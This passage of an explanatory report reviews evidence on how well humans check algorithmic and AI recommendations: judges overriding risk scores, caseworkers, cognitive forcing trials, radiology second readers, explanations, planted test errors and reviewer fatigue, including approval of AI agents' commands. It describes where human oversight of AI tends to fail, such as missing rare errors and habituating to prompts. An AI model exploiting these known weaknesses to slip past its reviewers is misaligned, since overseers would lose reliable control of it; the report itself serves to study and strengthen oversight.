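| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Overrides 300 at random | 60 | 240 | 380 |
| Overrides 300 selectively | 180 | 120 | 140 |

The selective judge reduces mistakes because most of the recommendations they override are wrong, which is harder to achieve when wrong recommendations are rare.

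*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) provides the best evidence on how well judges override algorithms. It found that 90% of judges in one US city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Most judges' overrides were no better than random ones.

Because this study has no random assignment of scores, Angelova and colleagues need another way to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. They can't assume that a jailed defendant resembles a released one with the same score, because the judge may have noticed a danger that the records don't show. They use the court's random assignment of cases to judges, which means that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

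For example, suppose a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them commit a crime or miss court. A lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 225 of them do. If the lenient judge would also have released the strict judge's 700, the additional 200 account for 85 of the 225 failures, a rate of about 43%. The lenient judge's records therefore show how defendants jailed only by the strict judge would behave if released. For the 100 whom even the lenient judge jails, researchers still have to extrapolate or make assumptions.

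The better judges seem to make better use of information that the algorithm lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether a defendant will misbehave. So extra information helps only officials who can tell which of it matters.

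In the Dane County trial, the judge made fewer unnecessary demands for cash bail than the PSA would have. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings above, because the courts and algorithms differed and the trial had only one judge. The override study covered 62 judges, so its better-performing 10% is about six people. If judges elsewhere vary as much, a trial with a single judge could give a misleading result in either direction.

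The Allegheny workers also chose well in at least one respect, since many of the families they investigated despite scores that were too low turned out to need services. But nobody visited the families whose cases were closed, so it is hard to tell whether workers were right to close them, just as it is hard to tell whether a judge was right to jail a defendant.

More accurate predictions don't necessarily lead to better public decisions, because many of these decisions balance risk against other goals, as Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. In Allegheny County, the tool alone would have led to investigations in 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of other cases. With workers making the decisions, the rates were 62% and 53%, which reduced the gap from 15 percentage points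 to 9. Counting every departure from the score as an error would hide this effect.

### How often judges see scores

In Dane County, the judge saw the PSA only for even-numbered cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that seeing a score in only half of cases could change how a judge responds to it. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently might ignore a score that is often missing but use one that is always available.

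In one of their models, the probability that a judge follows a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected is

J = b + as,

where b is the judge's basic willingness to follow the algorithm, s is the share of earlier cases that came with a score, and a is how strongly that share affects the judge. Suppose that b is 0.2 and a is 0.4, and that the algorithm recommends cash bail in 25% of cases in which the judge would have chosen release, but never the reverse. If half of cases come with a score, J is 0.4, and seeing a score raises the use of cash bail by 10 percentage points. If every case comes with one, J is 0.6 and the rise is 15 points. A trial like the one in Dane County would then underestimate the effect of introducing the score everywhere.

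A trial that shows scores in half of cases could also overestimate the effect of full use. In another of Raji and Liu's models, judges can respond to only a limited number of high-risk warnings, so they pay less attention to each one as warnings become more common.

Raji and Liu simulated such responses by reassigning the Dane County cases to imaginary judges. Changing how often each judge saw scores altered the scores' estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. They programmed the judges to respond to this exposure, so the simulation shows how much it could matter, not whether it affects real judges. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found no significant sign that earlier cases influenced later ones. Raji and Liu reply that its test changed the order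 of cases but kept the share with a score at one half, so it could not detect an effect of how often judges see scores.

A trial could test the idea by giving some judges scores in every case and others in none. It would need many judges, because they differ so much from one another, and it would have to last long enough to show whether their responses change. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research by Stevenson and Doleac in which recommendations influenced sentencing less over time. The first model would predict the opposite if exposure kept growing. A single-session experiment could not detect a rise or a fall in influence over time.

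### From risk scores to generated text

Most risk tools in use are old statistical models rather than modern AI, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Officials may respond differently to a language model that summarises a case and explains what to do. A score comes without reasons, so an official who wants to understand the case has to read the file, but a fluent summary may make reading it seem unnecessary.

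De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own findings. The Allegheny tool did not display the facts behind its score. If it had, workers might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records. If they had stopped checking, they would probably have missed more of the families whose scores were too low. A generated summary that wrongly listed no earlier reports for a family would create the same risk.

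The gaps in a risk score are also easier to learn than those in a language model. Caseworkers in Douglas County knew that their tool ignored the current report, so they knew where their own information was better. A language model can read the report, the family's history and the notes of earlier visits, and make a mistake about any of them. Officials could not assume that it lacked any particular kind of information.

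In other ways, text is easier to check than a score. An official can look up whether a family has had earlier reports, but a score predicts whether a child will be safe next year, which no file can confirm yet. The assistant that helped law students review debt cases quoted the passages it relied on, and the students caught most of its mistakes. Officials might therefore catch more errors in a summary that quotes the file than in a score, if they have time to open the file and keep doing so after months of accurate summaries.

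## Do remedies that improve checking in experiments work in deployment?

If officials are likely to stop opening the file, their office can change the procedure to require this step or make it easier. Researchers have proposed many such remedies for careless checking but have tested most of them only in short experiments. The tests in working settings mostly involve human colleagues or older technology, so they are indirect evidence about modern AI.

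### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to think. In one common form, the checker must record an answer before seeing the AI's. Medicine and aviation use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

In an influential early test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing conditions, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before the suggestion appeared.

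| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, but it undid less than half of the damage those suggestions caused. On questions the AI got wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people without AI.

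Forcing also seems to have lowered accuracy on the questions that the AI got right. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so a 19-point gain on those questions should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. It rose by only 1 point, which implies a loss of about 5 points on the other questions. At those rates, forcing would lower average accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about 21% of the time. These estimates are rough, because the overall scores with and without forcing did not differ significantly.

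*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* points out that stricter forcing also tends to frustrate people. Participants in a 15-minute study mostly have to put up with it, but staff with a queue to clear might type anything into the first box to make the AI's answer appear.

### Doctors and a failing AI

A newer trial with doctors found no benefit from forcing. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes the study, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in November 2026. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them said without being asked that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

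The fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the physicians became less careful. Suppose they are right about 84% of sounds when the AI is right and 58% when it is wrong. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would score

0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 58 ≈ 81%,

and with an AI that is always wrong they would score 58%, without any change in how they check. Someone who followed the AI throughout the last block would have scored 0%, so the physicians must have overruled it on most sounds. What they mostly failed to do was recognise that the system had broken down, which matters because someone who recognises a breakdown can stop using the system.

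One group of physicians had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 physicians in the trial, the size of that gap is uncertain, so the result is better evidence that forcing physicians to form a view first brought no large benefit than that it did harm. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites other work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse.

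How well forcing works may depend on how good people's first answers are. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the researchers deliberately mismatched what physicians heard and what they saw, so a first impression could easily have been wrong. Committing to a wrong answer gives people no better reason to reject the AI's. The trial was also artificial in other ways. Neely notes that 38% of the participants were still in training and that the AI failed much more abruptly than most systems do.

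### Second readers in breast screening

Breast screening provides evidence about forming an independent view in ordinary work, although the other opinion comes from a colleague, not an AI. In England, two readers judge each woman's mammograms, and the software can hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readings with the first decision hidden and visible, using records of 1,119,191 women.

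When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. Professionals at work therefore seem to lean towards an opinion they have already seen, as experiments predict, but only by about 5 percentage points.

The effect on patients was smaller still. After other readers had settled the disagreements, the programme recalled 4.16% of women when the first decision was visible and 3.96% when it was hidden. It found cancer in 0.86% and 0.88% of women respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cooper and colleagues did not randomly assign the two arrangements. First readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women when the second reader worked blind, so something else about those screening centres probably explains part of the difference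 in recall.

Committing first could also make people cling to their own view. The child-welfare teams in Douglas County, who discussed each report before seeing its risk score, almost never changed a decision because of the score. But radiologists in the German screening study accepted more than 1,000 warnings about examinations in which they had found nothing suspicious. Perhaps a warning about a particular image is easier to act on than a risk score between 1 and 20, since the radiologist can look at the image again.

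Adding a second reader seems to work better in practice than some experiments suggest. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that Wolfe and colleagues found a second searcher tended to miss the same rare targets as the first. But Cooper and colleagues cite an analysis of the English breast screening programme in which two readers, with others settling disagreements, found more cancers and recalled fewer women than one reader would have. The cancers that only the second reader found were smaller and less aggressive, so finding them may bring less benefit than their number suggests.

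Second readers are expensive, so an organisation may want to use them only on the cases where they are most likely to help. The Swedish trial used AI scores to choose those cases and found more cancers, but the radiologists also saw the AI's marks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing cases well. Anthropic's auto mode goes further and proceeds without asking for the user's approval.

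### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

Many designers expected people to catch more of an AI's errors if they could see its reasons. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Crowdworkers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighting of the words that most influenced the recommendation.

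On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI 84%, and people who saw its recommendation and confidence 89%. People who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out. Badly chosen highlights were probably not the cause, because phrases that one of the researchers highlighted by hand did no better.

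*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found conditions in which explanations did help. Online participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

In the largest mazes, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when they could see the path. Seeing the path made no clear difference in smaller mazes, probably because people could easily solve those without it. A written list of moves, such as "left, up, right", contained the same information but was tedious to follow, and it worked no better than having no explanation.

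Vasconcelos et al. explain these results in terms of costs and benefits. In a simplified version of their idea, a person checks an answer only if

eHV > C,

where e is the probability that the AI is wrong, H the probability that checking reveals the error, V the value of avoiding it and C the effort of checking. Highlighting the path lowers C. Paying more for a correct answer raises V, and when the researchers raised the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. The hotel-review experiment, in which a penalty hardly changed accuracy, fits the same formula if H was close to zero.

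Under the formula, an explanation could also help less at work if the AI there is wrong less often. With a 50-cent bonus, a check that always reveals errors is worth 10 cents if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, but only half a cent if it is wrong 1% of the time. An explanation that makes checking worthwhile in the experiment might therefore fail to do so with a more accurate AI, unless the errors do much more harm.

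A wrong maze path visibly crosses a wall, but most explanations also lack such a clear sign of error, and a fluent argument has none. In one version of the maze task, the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 participants who saw it never followed a wrong suggestion. But a real system that could mark its own errors in this way could avoid making them. *Who Does What?* warns that explanations may lead people to accept wrong predictions if they believe a language model's explanation faithfully reflects how it reached its answer.

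The nearest equivalent in office work is an explanation that people can check against a source other than the AI, such as the quotations that law students could open in the original debt files. A list of arguments can also help if it includes reasons against the AI's answer, as it did in the experiment on reporting illegal posts. None of the studies described here randomly varied the explanations that staff saw during routine work, so they don't show how often busy reviewers would use either kind.

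### Planting errors

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an employer can deliberately add some. These seeded errors give checkers more to find and provide frequent feedback. They also let the employer measure how well checkers detect errors.

Chen and Howe tested the idea in two laboratory experiments. Volunteers looked for rotated letters in one and blurry discs resembling tumours in the other. Only 4% of the ordinary images contained a target. In one procedure, two people searched every image. In the other, one person searched each ordinary image, plus enough images with planted targets to raise the share containing a target to 44%. Participants knew about the planted targets and received feedback on them.

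When targets were planted, people found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report a target, but Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling targets from non-targets. In the experiment with letters, people also spent longer on images they judged to contain no target, 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5, so the procedure took more time for the same number of images. Chen and Howe had planned a clinical trial but decided they could not recommend one.

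Planting errors may still be useful despite their result. They compared it with having a second reader, which many organisations can't afford, and some jobs would benefit from a less strict criterion. In two earlier studies that Chen and Howe describe, one with professional cervical cancer screeners and one with baggage screeners, short bursts of frequent targets also improved discriminability.

Planted errors need to resemble the real ones. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, tools that appeared often helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planting spelling mistakes in code would therefore probably do little to help reviewers find security flaws.

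### False threats at airports

Many airports already plant errors in everyday work. Software adds an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was false. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that, under EU rules, many airports make screeners retrain and pass a test before returning to work if they detect too few of these false threats.

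Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined about 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared how well screeners detected these threats with how they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the real items on average. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the false threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

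Detection rates did not carry over as well. Screeners detected a larger share of the false threats than of the real items, and Buser and colleagues warn that someone who detects 90% of the false threats shouldn't be expected to detect 90% of real ones. Unrealistic images may explain part of the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners judged that 34% of a sample of images looked artificial or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

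Artificial images explain only a little of the screeners' success, though. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) gave 83 screeners a simulated version of their job. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the other items were easier to spot, but they estimate that fixing this would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

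The airport data support using planted errors to compare checkers, but they don't show that planting errors improves detection. All the screeners saw planted threats, so there was no comparison group. Scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had learned to recognise the planted images. The data also lack a usable false alarm rate, so the researchers could not test whether screeners had become better at detecting threats or only more willing to raise an alarm.

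### What code and clinical review would need

Planting errors in other jobs requires a safe way to remove the ones that people miss. This is easiest for an agent's permission prompts, because the software can display a dangerous command without running it, as Anthropic did in its study. For code, the software could block a merge until it has restored the correct version. Clinical notes are harder, because a doctor who misses a planted dosing error might repeat it to a nurse or order a test based on it before the software corrects the note. Hospitals could instead plant errors in copies of old notes, but doctors would know that these were tests and would remember the visits less well.

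An employer also needs enough planted errors to judge individuals fairly. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted errors per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average detection rate was below 90%. At that reliability, 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was noise. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a score can affect someone's job, requires nearly four times as many planted errors.

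The airport projected false threats onto 2.9% of images. At that rate, the time needed to plant 100 errors would vary widely across hypothetical but plausible workloads.

| Work | Items per day | Planted errors per day | Working days to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | 100 | 2.9 | 34 |
| Clinical notes | 20 | 0.58 | 172 |
| Pull requests | 5 | 0.145 | 690 |

For pull requests, the AI model would probably change several times before an employer could rate a single reviewer, so measuring a whole team is more realistic. If reviewers catch 80% of 100 planted errors spread across the team, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, or somewhat more if the reviewers differ greatly.

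Planted errors can also mislead the people who check for them. Buser and colleagues caution that screeners who see threats only as projected images may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the software reports that it added no image. A code reviewer who found a real flaw might likewise dismiss it as another test. An employer that plants errors would also have to track needless rejections.

### Breaks and rotation

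Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee agents to protect their attention. Laboratory research on vigilance seems to support this, because detection often falls after about half an hour of monitoring. But studies of experts at work suggest that time spent monitoring is a smaller problem than that research implies.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, describe a randomised trial with more than a million women in which the second reader went through each batch of mammograms in reverse order. The researchers hoped that the two readers would be freshest for different women and so catch more cancers between them, but the change had no effect.

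A later analysis of the trial's data helps explain why. Readers detected cancer equally well throughout sessions of up to 200 women. They recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman, and their average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Most of the recalls they avoided were false alarms, so overall accuracy improved. The recall rate rose again after a break. More frequent breaks might therefore have led to more needless recalls without finding more cancers.

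Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a field study at an airport in which screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20. In both settings, the people were trained experts who had some control over their breaks. A Norwegian screening study found that radiologists detected slightly fewer cancers as a session went on, but it could not rule out that they had left the harder cases until later.

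These results don't rule out a decline among people who approve an agent's commands. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts, though a short break might not help if habit was the cause. Rotation could also help in ways these studies did not test, such as giving developers time to write code themselves and maintain the skills they need to check it.

### Smaller effects at scale

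A remedy that improves checking in experiments may also work in deployment but have a much smaller effect there. Economists have measured such a gap for nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice, such as a reworded letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with all the trials run by two large American "nudge units", which do this work for governments. The units' 126 trials covered 23 million people.

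| Trials | Average increase in take-up | Relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the 7.3-point gap, or about 5 points, to selective publication, made worse by small samples in the academic trials. Differences between the nudges themselves explain most of the rest.

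For example, suppose a nudge raises take-up by 2 percentage points, and many teams test it in trials so small that the standard error is 4 points. If journals publish only statistically significant increases, an estimate must be at least 7.8 points to be published. The average published effect would then be about 9.6 points, almost five times the true effect, even if every team worked honestly. If the standard error were half a point, nearly every trial would reach significance and the published average would be close to 2 points.

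Selective publication could also exaggerate the benefits of remedies for careless checking, since many experiments on these remedies are small too. The risk is lower for the main maze experiments by Vasconcelos et al., who registered their hypotheses in advance, though they did not do so for the experiment in which 15 people never followed a wrong suggestion. The risk is lower still for the trial of reading order, which was very large and found no effect.

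An employer can't use the nudge figures to estimate how much a particular remedy's effect will shrink in deployment. Increasing take-up of a programme is a different aim from catching errors, and a remedy that makes checking easier may hold up better than one that only reminds people to be careful. The comparison is more useful as a warning about forecasts. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) reported that most forecasters overestimated the effects of the nudge units' trials, while people who ran nudges for a living predicted them almost perfectly. Few people are likely to have comparable experience with AI oversight until more employers test remedies on their own staff and publish the results, including the failures.
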